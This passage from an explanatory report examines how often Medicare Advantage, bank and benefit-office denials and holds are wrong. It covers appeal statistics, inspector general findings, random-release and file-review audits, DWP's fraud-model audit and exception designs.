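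In an urgent case, Walter should therefore have an outside decision about six days after appealing, although extensions of up to 14 days are possible. CMS's flow chart of the process, *Medicare Managed Care (Part C)*, shows no statutory time limit for the higher levels, the judge and the Appeals Council. Without deadlines, those levels are more useful for recovering money than for getting a man with a broken hip into rehabilitation.

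If the plan approves Walter's stay and later stops paying, he has a separate, faster appeal. The plan must give him at least two days' notice. He then normally has until noon on the day before coverage ends to ask an outside body called a Quality Improvement Organization to review the decision.

### A blocked payment in the UK

The father whose bank froze his account over wedding deposits would face a different process. Since October 2024, a UK bank has been able to delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after the customer orders it, if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer. Unless the law forbids it, the bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and what it needs from him by the end of the first business day after the order.

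His first appeal is a phone call to the bank's fraud team. If that fails, he can make a formal complaint. The bank normally has 15 business days to answer a complaint about a payment, or 35 in exceptional cases. He then has six months to take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for customers. An investigator gives an opinion, and either side can ask an ombudsman for a final decision. The decision binds the bank if he accepts it, and if he doesn't, he can still sue.

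The delay usually ends long before the complaint is resolved. A formal complaint might get the customer compensation for a lost caterer, but it is too slow to get the caterer paid on time. If the bank suspects money laundering, it may also be a crime for its staff to tell him why they are holding the money, so he has nothing specific to rebut.

The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, so it can find against a bank that followed its own fraud rules exactly. In July 2025 the UK Treasury proposed limiting this power by treating firms as having acted fairly if they had complied with the financial regulator's rules.

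Medicare's reviewers have less freedom. Irene is in traditional Medicare, and under WISeR she can appeal only after having the injection. The regional claims contractor decides the first appeal and applies the same three-month criterion. Reviewers at later levels must follow national coverage rules, but they owe regional criteria "substantial deference" and may depart from them if they explain why. Irene could therefore get an exception, but probably only after losing her first appeal.

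### What the inspector general found

In June 2026, the US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) published two studies of Medicare Advantage refusals. One of them, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), covers requests for nursing facility admission that 19 Medicare Advantage organizations handled in June 2024. These organizations insured 29.3 million people, about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

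The organizations denied 12% of the requests, with individual rates from 0.4% to 23%. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the organizations reversed 95% of the denials they appealed. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth handled half of all the requests, including some for competing insurers. It denied 14%, compared with 11% when the organizations reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. On appeal, the organizations reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials.

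Medicare Advantage organizations also refused 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else. Some said that these residents could go back to their nursing home and get occasional nursing or outpatient therapy there, according to *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* from LeadingAge, an association of care providers that had asked for the study. LeadingAge also reports that appeals took six days on average and that 17% took ten days or more, usually with the patient waiting in a hospital bed.

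The second study, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two kinds of more intensive care at the same organizations. Long-term care hospitals treat patients with several serious conditions, who stay more than 25 days on average. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, for example after a stroke. The organizations reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, where the rate ranged from 14% at one organization to 86% at another.

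A lower overturn rate might suggest that these denials were sounder. But the organizations refused far more of the requests, 65% for long-term care hospitals and 54% for rehabilitation, and patients appealed more often, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). Applied to 1,000 requests of each kind, the percentages give:

| Per 1,000 requests | Nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term care hospital |
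|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | 120 | 540 | 650 |
| Appealed | 22 | 167 | 234 |
| Reversed | 21 | 72 | 84 |
| Never appealed | 98 | 373 | 416 |

Per 1,000 requests, appeals reversed four times as many denials for long-term care hospitals as for nursing facilities, even though the overturn rate for the hospitals was much lower.

### The 98 denials that nobody tested

Patients or their providers appealed about 22 of the 120 nursing-facility denials, and the organizations reversed about 21. If every reversal corrected an error and every denial upheld on appeal was right, then between 21 and 119 of the 120 denials were wrong, or 17% to 99%. The range runs from all 98 unappealed denials being right to all of them being wrong.

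In general, if people appeal a share *a* of denials and the payer reverses a share *r* of the appeals, the share of denials that were wrong lies between:

a × r and 1 − a × (1 − r)

The range is 13% to 82% for inpatient rehabilitation and 13% to 77% for long-term care hospitals. The minimum is similar for all three kinds of care, although the overturn rates vary from 36% to 95%.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about who appeals. If patients with a wrongful denial are *k* times as likely to appeal as patients with a correct one, a 95% overturn rate implies that the share of nursing-facility denials that were wrong is 19 / (19 + k). That share is 95% if both groups are equally likely to appeal and 79% if wrongly denied patients are five times as likely. It falls to half only if they are 19 times as likely. Most of these denials could have been right only if patients are extraordinarily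 good at recognizing a wrongful denial or if many of the reversals didn't correct errors, and the second explanation is more plausible.

Automatic independent review does little to test the other 98, because it starts only after a patient has appealed and lost. Only about one of the 120 nursing-facility denials would reach that review. UnitedHealth's November 2026 review of its medical policies doesn't test these denials either, because it did not evaluate how staff apply the policies, according to *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Parduhn, 2026).

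### KFF's figures for all kinds of care

The inspector general studied three kinds of care in one month. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) is broader and uses data that insurers report to CMS. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of those, at least in part. That comes to about 380,000 reversals and 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed. By the same reasoning as before, between 9% and 98% of the denials were wrong.

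For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a denial rate of 12% and an overturn rate of 67%. The changes from 2024 do not show that insurers became stricter in their first decisions or appeals, because KFF measured different things in the two years. The 2024 figures cover all insurers and include urgent requests. The 2025 figures come from the websites of the six largest insurers, which have about 69% of members, and both percentages cover only non-urgent requests. The insurers denied 10% of urgent requests.

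KFF also changed how it calculated the average. For 2024 it divided all denials by all requests, but most insurers published only percentages for 2025, so it weighted each insurer's denial rate by its number of members. In a hypothetical example, two insurers have 10 million members each. One receives one request per member and denies 17%, and the other receives three per member and denies 5%. Together they deny 3.2 million of 40 million requests, or 8%, but weighting by members gives 11%. KFF found that real insurers with fewer requests per member also tend to deny a larger share of them. Some of the apparent rise from 7.7% to 12% therefore comes from the change in method, though nobody can say how much without the insurers' counts.

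The overturn rates are also hard to interpret. The 2024 figure covers appeals to the insurer, while CMS now tells insurers to combine all levels of appeal in the 2025 measure. An insurer that reports overturning 0% of appeals doesn't have to say whether it received any. A rule CMS proposed in 2026 would require insurers to publish the counts and use standard definitions.

### Why a plan reverses itself

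The bounds assumed that a reversal means the first decision was wrong. The inspector general concluded that some patients were initially refused necessary care, and the naviHealth figures are consistent with this. In nearly every appealed case, the organization covering the patient disagreed with the contractor it had hired. According to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*, the inspector general suggests that the two may have interpreted Medicare's rules differently.

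AHIP, the insurers' trade association, disputes that conclusion. Its spokesperson, Chris Bond, said that the studies don't separate clinical refusals from administrative ones, and that providers often supply missing information on appeal (quoted in Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*). If so, many of the first decisions were correct given the information the reviewer had. Those decisions followed the rules and still harmed patients by making them wait for care they were entitled to. Better clinical reviewers wouldn't prevent this harm; the remedy would be to ask the hospital for the missing information before refusing.

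Missing documents probably don't explain everything. Hospitals can leave papers out of rehabilitation requests too, yet insurers reversed fewer than half of those denials on appeal. Hospitals' paperwork alone is also unlikely to produce denial rates ranging from 0.4% to 23%, unless some insurers require far more documents than others.

An insurer may also reverse a denial that it still thinks was right. If it upholds the denial, the case automatically goes to independent review, and a loss there hurts the plan's star rating, a public quality score. KFF suggests that insurers who expect few appeals may prefer to give in when one arrives. In 2025, insurers reversed only 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care and 43% in plans sold on the government's insurance marketplace, where upheld denials don't automatically go to outside review. The comparison is rough because the patients and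 treatments differ. UnitedHealth reversed 81% in its Medicaid plans without any automatic review, so such review can't be the only reason insurers reverse denials.

Denials of inpatient rehabilitation and long-term care hospital stays can also go to independent review, but insurers usually upheld them. Money could explain the difference. In 2023, traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a nursing-facility stay, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for a long-term care hospital stay, so reversing a denial costs insurers least for nursing facilities, where they did it most often. But three kinds of care are too few to establish a pattern, and insurers may have better medical grounds for denying the expensive ones if a cheaper facility would do.

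These explanations would leave different evidence in the case files. A document that arrived between the denial and the reversal would support the late-paperwork explanation. If nothing changed, either the first decision was wrong or the insurer gave in. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher quoted by Connole, wants insurers to explain each reversal, which would also show when the patient's condition had changed. The inspector general couldn't determine from its data whether the denials were appropriate, and plans to read a sample of case files. It also recommended that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests, but CMS neither agreed nor disagreed.

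### Does nH Predict have a 90% error rate?

The Lokken plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knew about the 90% error rate, a figure they base on successful appeals. BenefitsPRO (2023) says these were reversals by federal administrative law judges, while Healthcare Dive refers to appeals generally. If the figure comes mainly from judges' rulings, it reflects a particularly unusual group of cases, because a Medicare Advantage case normally reaches a judge only after the plan and the independent reviewer have both upheld the denial.

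The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If 2 in 1,000 denials are appealed and 90% of those are reversed, the share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 0.2% to 99.98%. These figures may help explain why an insurer would expect to get away with wrongful denials, but they can't show how many there were. The 0.2% figure also doesn't apply to Medicare Advantage, whose patients appeal far more often. It comes from KFF's analysis of 2021 denials in plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace.

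The inspector general's 97% figure is better evidence for the plaintiffs because it comes from a federal study and concerns the company that developed the tool. But it covers refused admissions, while the best-known allegation is that UnitedHealth cut stays short. The published findings also don't identify which denials involved the model.

The 97% is also not an error rate for all of naviHealth's decisions. The company denied 140 of every 1,000 nursing-facility requests, so it wrongly refused at most 14% of them. Calculating an error rate for nH Predict would require comparing the days it predicted with the days patients turned out to need, and reversed denials don't provide that comparison. The dispute was still in court in September 2026, when the defendants filed their *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

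### Why few people appeal

Many people don't know they can appeal a claim denial. In a 2023 KFF survey of insured adults, only 40% said they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. About half weren't sure, and the rest thought they had no such right.

People who know they can appeal may still be unable to. Yaver points out that appealing is tiring even on a good day and may be especially hard for older people with cognitive decline. Their relatives may be dealing with Medicare's rules for the first time during a family emergency. This makes the 40% denial rate for nursing-home residents more worrying, because many of them have dementia and depend on someone else to appeal.

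The amount at stake seems to matter too. Patients and providers appealed 36% of denials for long-term care hospitals and 31% for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with 11.5% across all Medicare Advantage care. Hospitals probably account for part of the difference, since they want to free beds and have staff who know how to appeal. A patient denied coverage for a $350 blood test may well decide that an appeal isn't worth an evening of paperwork.

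Differences among insurers also suggest that appeal rates depend on more than patients' knowledge. In 2024, patients and providers appealed 1.6% of Kaiser's denials and 19.9% of CVS Health's, according to KFF. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may settle many disagreements with the plan before a formal denial, or may be slower to challenge the plan.

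Some patients don't appeal because their doctor sends a new request or finds another treatment, or because they accept the refusal. The 98 untested denials therefore can't all be cases in which someone gave up on care they needed. The figures don't fully support Henry's claim in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, an American Medical Association article, that many patients who didn't appeal missed necessary treatment they would likely have received by appealing. That is probably true of some patients, but the claim assumes that people who didn't appeal had cases about as strong as those of people who did.

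Winning an appeal doesn't undo the delay. Initial denials delayed care at inpatient rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals by five to six days on average, and many Medicare Advantage members pay a daily charge while they wait in the hospital. The inspector general, quoted by Henry, notes that brain-injury patients who wait longer for a rehabilitation bed recover less function. A patient who expects to wait a week for an answer may reasonably choose to go home without the care.

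### Appeal letters written by AI

Claimable, Counterforce Health and Fight Health Insurance offer software that uses language models to help patients draft appeals. Claimable has advertised a success rate above 80%, but without a comparison group, that figure doesn't show whether the software helps. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 80.7% of all appealed denials in 2024. A fair test would compare similar denials appealed with and without the software, but no published trial seems to have done this for health insurance.

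The closest evidence comes from banking. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin, in *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, used software that detects AI-written text to analyze more than a million complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They estimated that using a language model made a customer more likely to get relief from the company, and their experiments suggested that the models made complaints clearer and more persuasive. The detector will have misclassified some complaints. Showing that a patient needs daily nursing is also a different task from clearly explaining a disputed bank fee. An AI-written letter can quote the plan's criteria, but it can't supply a therapist's note that nobody sent, and it may cite a medical study that doesn't exist.

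There is little sign so far that AI has increased the number of appeals. People appealed 11.7% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, although AI tools have spread since then. In Indiana, appeals to health insurers nearly doubled from 873 in 2024 to 1,631 in 2025, according to the state's *Grievance and Appeal Statistics*, but there were 2,484 in 2023, when more companies reported. Of the appeals that insurers either upheld or overturned, they overturned 42% in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. Neither the number of appeals in Indiana nor the share overturned shows a steady trend that AI could explain.

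A future study of AI appeal letters should count how many denied patients end up with care, because the overturn rate could fall even if the letters helped. Out of 100 nursing-facility denials, patients and providers now appeal 18 and win about 17. If the letters raised the number of appeals to 50 and only 70% succeeded, 35 patients would win.

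## How audits find wrongful blocks and denials

Appeal statistics can't show how many denials were wrong, because most people who are denied never appeal. Auditors can get a better estimate by picking cases at random and finding out what is missing from the payer's records.

### Why a payer's records overstate its accuracy

In the earlier example, a bank's screen stopped 11,780 payments in a month, of which 1,800 were fraudulent. Suppose a fifth of the 9,980 honest customers phone the bank, prove who they are and get their payments released. The bank's records then show 1,996 mistakes. Nobody has contested the other 9,784 stops, so a manager may count them all as fraud prevented and report a precision of 83% when the true figure is 15%.

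The bank can't see the error because it never learns what a blocked payment would have led to. When it wrongly lets a payment through, the victim usually reports the theft. When it wrongly blocks one, the only evidence is the customer's protest. If p is the true precision and r is the share of honest customers who manage to clear themselves, the bank's records will show:

recorded precision = 1 − (1 − p) × r

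So a worse helpline makes the screen look better. If only a tenth of blocked honest customers reach the helpline instead of a fifth, recorded precision rises from 83% to 91.5%, although the screen hasn't changed. If the bank then trains its next model on these records, the model will learn that most payments like the father's wedding deposits were fraudulent.

### Releasing a random sample

The bank can measure its precision by letting some flagged payments through. It picks 400 of them at random, releases them and waits until any fraud should have come to light, perhaps three months. If 60 prove fraudulent, precision is 15%. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

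1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 0.035

The true figure is probably between 11.5% and 18.5%. Halving this margin of error requires releasing four times as many payments. Staff must not choose which payments to release, because they would pick the ones that look harmless and the audit would underestimate fraud.

With the earlier figures of £500 lost per fraud and £50 of harm per honest payment stopped, the 60 frauds cost £30,000 and the 340 honest customers avoid £17,000 of harm, so the test costs £13,000 overall. The test costs less among payments that only just crossed the threshold. In the earlier example, 3% of these low-scoring stops were fraudulent, so releasing 400 of them would let through about 12 frauds, costing £6,000, and spare honest customers £19,400 of harm. These are also the payments the bank most needs to know about when deciding whether to raise the threshold.

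Random release is wrong when it exposes someone else to a loss that the payer can't make up for. A bank that suspects a scammer is tricking a widow into sending her savings shouldn't release the payment to improve its statistics. A tax agency shouldn't release a refund to a suspected identity thief if the real taxpayer would then spend a year and a half fixing the problem. A test can also be too expensive if it might release a payment as large as a £300,000 house deposit. The bank could leave out payments above £1,000, but its result would then apply only to smaller ones.

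When a benefit office releases a flagged case, no victim will phone to report that the claimant has moved abroad, so the office has to investigate the case itself. It could keep paying a random half of the flagged families while it investigates all of them. Comparing the two halves would also show whether suspending payments makes families more likely to reply. HMRC's Child Benefit pilot couldn't test this because HMRC suspended everyone's payments. If a family in the paid half turns out to be ineligible, the office should consider writing off the overpayment, because it chose to keep paying.

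### An audit of a fraud model in use

People waiting for their first Universal Credit payment can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance. A machine-learning model scores the requests, and an employee decides whether to pay the ones it rates as high-risk. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) is DWP's own audit of the model for the year to March 2025, when DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

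DWP mixed randomly chosen low-risk requests in with the high-risk ones. It didn't tell employees the risk rating or that a model had referred the case, so they had less reason to assume fraud. They judged the model's picks fraudulent 2.9 times as often as requests in a random comparison sample. (DWP describes that sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that meant half and half, the ratio could never exceed 2, so DWP presumably took the same fraction of each group or adjusted the result.)

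A ratio of 2.9 could mean 6% against 2%, or 58% against 20%. The audit doesn't include either percentage, so it doesn't show whether most of the people referred were honest. It also counts a referral as correct whenever the employee refused to pay, so an honest applicant who couldn't satisfy the employee counts as a fraud caught. Random sampling determines which cases to examine, but someone still has to find out whether each one was fraud.

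The same weakness affects the savings figure. Schofield, then the department's top official, told MPs in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million in three years (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025). This figure comes from about 7,000 requests that employees refused, so any refusal of an honest person also counts as a saving. He also said that DWP had no formal program of random checks to measure fraud in advances and inferred the level from wider statistics. Its estimates were £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million for 2024–25. Because these ranges overlap, fraud might not have fallen at all.

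The audit is more informative about who gets referred. In this table, 1 means the same chance as the comparison group:

| Group | Compared with | Chance of referral | Chance that a referral ended in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
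| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 far more often than people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were much less likely to end in refusal. DWP accepted that the model wasn't working as well as expected for some age groups and said it would retrain it. (People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.)

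DWP treats it as a good sign when both figures are above 1 or both are below it. This test is weak. Couples pass it, even though the model referred them nearly as often as single people and their referrals were only about a quarter as likely to end in refusal. Employees refused about the same share of referrals for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, but the model referred non-UK nationals much more often, so they were more than twice as likely to be checked and then have the advance approved.

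DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of unfair treatment and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It points out that a person makes every decision and that the median time for approved high-risk requests was only one day longer. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and it excludes refused requests. DWP tested only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people referred had answered its equality questions.

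Outside pressure helped make these figures public. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an earlier internal analysis through a freedom of information request, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The charity says DWP committed to publishing such work after criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

DWP is now testing another model, which would choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab who found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error. To judge the new model, DWP would have to compare it with random selection. Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias* reports that in 2023 an MP asked officials why they were paying for targeted reviews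 that found errors in 30% of claims, the same share as random sampling. The official in charge replied that AI could achieve a "higher hit rate".

### Reviewing denied claims again

Health insurers' denials are easier to audit than fraud blocks because independent doctors can review the same file without reversing the denial. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used this method to review denials by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which covered nearly 80% of the program's members.

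The investigators collected every denial these insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, nearly 283,000. They sampled 250 refusals of prior authorization and 250 refusals to pay for care already given. After they removed cases that weren't real denials, such as duplicate bills, 430 were left.

The investigators sampled a smaller fraction of cases from insurers with many denials, to avoid swamping them with requests for files, and weighted the cases to correct for this. The two insurers that denied the most prior authorizations had 5,177 such denials between them, and the investigators sampled 50, so each represented about 104. For the nine insurers with the fewest, each sampled case represented about 21.

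Experts in Medicare billing checked every case against the rules the insurer had cited. A doctor also read the medical records in 162 cases. If the doctor thought the care was necessary, a panel of three doctors had to agree before the case could count against the insurer. If the doctor thought it unnecessary, the denial normally stood without a panel. This made it harder to find a denial wrongful than to uphold it.

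The investigators estimated that 13% of the prior authorization denials, or 1,631 requests in that week, met Medicare's coverage rules. They estimated that 18% of the payment denials, or about 29,000, met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's billing rules. These estimates are fairly rough. If the error rate was similar at every insurer, the sample sizes imply margins of error of about 5 percentage points for prior authorization and 7 for payments.

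The 13% is much lower than the overturn rates on appeal, but both figures can be right because so few people appeal. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 1.5 million prior authorization requests and reversed about 86,000 of those refusals, or 6%, on appeal. If 13% of the refusals were wrong, appeals probably corrected fewer than half of the wrong ones.

Many of the wrongful refusals came from rules insurers had added themselves. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Its policy treated a cane and a walker as the same kind of device and allowed one every five years. Medicare's criteria for walkers had no such limit, and the doctors found the patient couldn't walk safely with only a cane. In other cases, insurers asked for documents they already had and denied the request when nobody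 sent them again.

Software caused some of the payment denials. One insurer's system was supposed to send a bill to a person for review if the provider had several tax numbers. Instead, it picked the wrong number itself, so a physical therapist appeared to be outside the insurer's network. The sample contained only one bill with this fault, for $108, but the insurer then searched for others and found up to 163 more that might have had the same problem. Unlike people's scattered mistakes, a programming error usually repeats, so auditors who find one should ask for every case that went through the same code.

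CMS accepted all three of the study's recommendations. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, CMS issued guidance on insurers' own medical criteria in 2023, told insurers in 2024 to look for manual and system errors, and updated its audit instructions in 2025. These actions don't show that the share of wrong denials has fallen from 13%. At the time of the study, CMS's own audits sampled denials but didn't calculate that share. The inspector general now plans to read case files, but only for care after a hospital stay, so they won't give a comparable figure for all kinds of care.

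### Why "was the rule followed?" is the wrong question

Whether an audit finds an error can depend on which rules the auditor applies. The walker refusal was correct under the insurer's policy, but the inspector general counted it as an error under Medicare's rules. An audit using Medicare's rules would still find Irene's refusal correct, because the three-month requirement is Medicare's own.

Suppose an auditor reviews 100 cases in which Ruth's office stopped a tenant's allowance. For each case, the auditor checks whether the office correctly applied the rule to the data it held and whether the rule was meant to reach that tenant.

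| | Rule meant to reach the tenant | Rule not meant to reach the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Rule correctly applied | 68 | 20 |
| Rule wrongly applied | 4 | 8 |

An ordinary compliance audit covers only the first question and reports 12 errors. It passes the decisions about the 20 tenants in the top right, including Ruth, who was in the hospital, and anyone whose employer filed their wages twice. Those decisions harmed the tenants but followed the rules, so a more careful compliance audit would pass them too.

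The UK National Audit Office's annual audit of benefit spending, *Report on Accounts* (2026), puts "unfulfilled eligibility" at £3.7 billion in 2025–26. This is money that people would have received if they had told DWP about a change such as a worsening disability. The auditors count the spending as regular because claimants aren't legally entitled to more until they report the change. They still publish the figure, but it doesn't affect whether the accounts pass.

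That audit also can't count claims that were wrongly stopped, because it relies on DWP's yearly sample of claims, which is unlikely to include claims DWP has already closed. The department has a strong reason to reduce overpayments and underpayments, because its accounts have failed the test for them 38 years in a row, but it doesn't face the same annual test for people it wrongly cut off.

### What an effects audit measures

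An effects audit starts with the people whose payments stopped and asks what happened to them. It can cover at least three things.

Hardship includes missed rent, borrowing, skipped medicine and lost housing. The auditor needs a comparison group, because people on housing allowance often struggle with rent anyway. If 30% of tenants whose payments were stopped fell behind on rent, compared with 12% of similar tenants whose payments continued, the stop probably accounts for about 18 of the 30 percentage points. The worst-affected people are the hardest to survey, since a tenant who has lost her home won't answer a letter sent there. Eviction records can supply some of the missing data.

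Audits understate how long people wait for wrongly stopped payments if they average only the restored cases. Suppose an office wrongly stops payments to 100 people. It restores 60 after an average of 10 days, and the other 40 people are still waiting after 90 days. The average wait for all 100 is then at least 42 days, and it rises every day until the office restores the rest. The wait should also be counted from the day the payment stops, which the IRS did not do for its 13-day average.

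The auditor should also split the results by group, as DWP did for age. A sample of 400 may contain only eight people who were in hospital, too few to learn much from, so auditors may have to search the records for groups that the rule is likely to affect by accident.

An effects audit gives the people who can change a rule a count of whom it reaches and what it does to them. They can still decide that the harm is acceptable, so the audit doesn't overrule anyone. This answers the objection that auditors have no business deciding what a rule was for. Legislators may have known, for example, that the eight-week limit would catch hospital patients and accepted it to save money. Two auditors could also disagree about which column a tenant belongs in, so to make the count more reliable, they can classify each case separately and publish how often they disagreed.

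### Deleting records on purpose

Testers can find some wrongful stops before a system goes live. They take old cases with known answers, add errors to the input records and count how many payments the software would have stopped.

In the earlier travel-data example, testers would delete 1% of the return journeys from complete records. If the number of flags rises from 100 to 199, the program has treated everyone with a missing return record as a suspected emigrant. A safer program would still flag 100 and list the other 99 as "unknown".

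Real gaps in data cluster, so as well as deleting records at random, the testers should remove every journey through one airport, or every wage record from one employer, and see who loses money. Deleting all the flights into Dublin would have shown what happens to someone like Orla. The testers should also delay a feed by a week, send the same wage file twice and supply yesterday's balance with today's date. Before each test, they should write down the acceptable result, such as "no payment stops only because a record is missing", so that they aren't tempted to accept whatever the software does.

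The test should cover the staff and letters as well as the software. Before HMRC moved its payroll check to the end of the process, it could have replayed the pilot's cases in the new order and seen that 527 more families would lose their payments. A replay can't show how people would respond to a letter, so a small live trial is still necessary.

### Warning signs after launch

Audits take months, so a payer also needs a measure it can check every week. The number of calls per open case is useful because worried people phone long before they appeal. HMRC tracked this number during its Child Benefit rollout but kept opening new inquiries after it had more than tripled.

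A payer can decide beforehand how large a rise in calls should trigger a pause. If 1,000 cases are open and 4% of people normally call in a week, it should expect 40 calls. Chance alone would rarely push that above 59 (three standard deviations above the average), so a week with 130 calls, or 13%, would be far outside the normal range. With only 100 open cases, the limit is about 10 calls, or 10%, so a small pilot may reveal only a very large rise.

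A count of calls to the payer should include those that nobody answered. Once the payer's lines are full, the number of answered calls stays steady however many people are trying to get through. Other signs of wrongful blocks and denials include letters returned by the post office, the share of holds lifted within two weeks, and a sudden rise in the denial rate for one kind of claim.

### The Senate investigation of 2024

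In spring 2023, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began an inquiry that focused largely on denial rates for particular kinds of care. The subcommittee requested records from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together insured nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members, according to the American Academy of Audiology. Its staff reviewed more than 280,000 documents.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined three insurers. Its main finding, as summarized by the American Hospital Association (2024), was that all three refused care after a hospital stay at far higher rates than other care between 2019 and 2022. The subcommittee's staff concluded that the insurers were targeting expensive stays to raise profits.

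A sharp rise in denials for one type of care might barely change an insurer's overall denial rate. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests are for care after a hospital stay. If the denial rate for those 50 doubles from 11% to 22%, as UnitedHealth's roughly did, the overall rate rises by only about half a percentage point.

Internal documents can also show what managers intended, which a random sample of files can't. But the denial rates don't show how many of the refused patients met Medicare's rules, and the report came from the majority party's staff. The two kinds of evidence work best together, because auditors can use unusual rates to decide where to look and then review files to find out what went wrong. According to AJMC, a managed-care journal, the subcommittee recommended a similar approach, in which CMS would collect more detailed data by type of service and audit insurers after sharp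 rises in denials. It also wanted rules to limit the influence of predictive software on staff.

The inquiry's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley have since written to the three insurers. Their letter, published by Blumenthal's office, cites two newer inspector general reports. The senators say the findings closely match those from 2024.

### The insurance commissioners' questionnaire

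In March 2026, twelve states began testing a broader approach, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, which is a set of questions about how insurers use and control AI. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate their work, developed the tool. The participating states are California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin.

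Regulators piloted a set of questions about insurers' AI systems in examinations of how insurers treat customers, in financial examinations and in general inquiries (NAIC, 2026). A state can follow the first questions with more detailed ones about particular systems. Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot* lists inaccuracy, discrimination, lack of transparency and privacy risks as the possible consumer harms that regulators were looking for. The AI uses that interest regulators include claims decisions and fraud detection.

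The questionnaire is optional. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, described it as one more choice for regulators conducting an examination, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025). The commissioners deliberately kept the pilot broad and planned to narrow the questions before adopting a final version. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) reports that surveys of the participating companies were due to run until September 30 and that a new draft was expected to open for public comment that month.

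An insurer could give good answers about its committees, policies and testing and still deny valid claims, so the questionnaire can't replace a review of actual files. An insurer might also leave simple software out of a survey about AI if it doesn't consider the software an algorithm. Cigna denied in court that PxDx was one. Regulators could address both problems by asking every insurer for a random sample of its automated denials, whatever software produced them, and having independent reviewers read the files.

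## Exception paths and safer defaults

An audit may eventually lead Ruth's office to change its eight-week rule, but she needs her rent money while she is still in hospital. Whether she gets it depends on what the office does while her case is in doubt and whether anyone there can take the case out of the automated process. The table lists the main designs in roughly the order a case would reach them.

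| Design | What triggers it | Who can use it | How people can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second data source | A flag | The payer's staff or software | Staying on a UK payroll after moving abroad |
| Notice before suspension | A flag that survives the checks | Everyone flagged | Ignoring the letter to collect another month's money |
| Payment until a hearing | An appeal before the cut-off date | Claimants who appeal in time | Appealing a hopeless case to keep the payments coming |
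| Provisional credit | A reported bank error that takes time to investigate | Account holders | Disputing a genuine purchase and spending the credit |
| Partial hold | Suspicion about one sum | The bank | Withdrawing other stolen money from the same account |
| Automatic release or approval | A missed deadline | Everyone, without asking | Refusing a request just before the deadline |
| Exemption for a good record | A high past approval rate | Doctors and hospitals | Ordering doubtful care once exempt |
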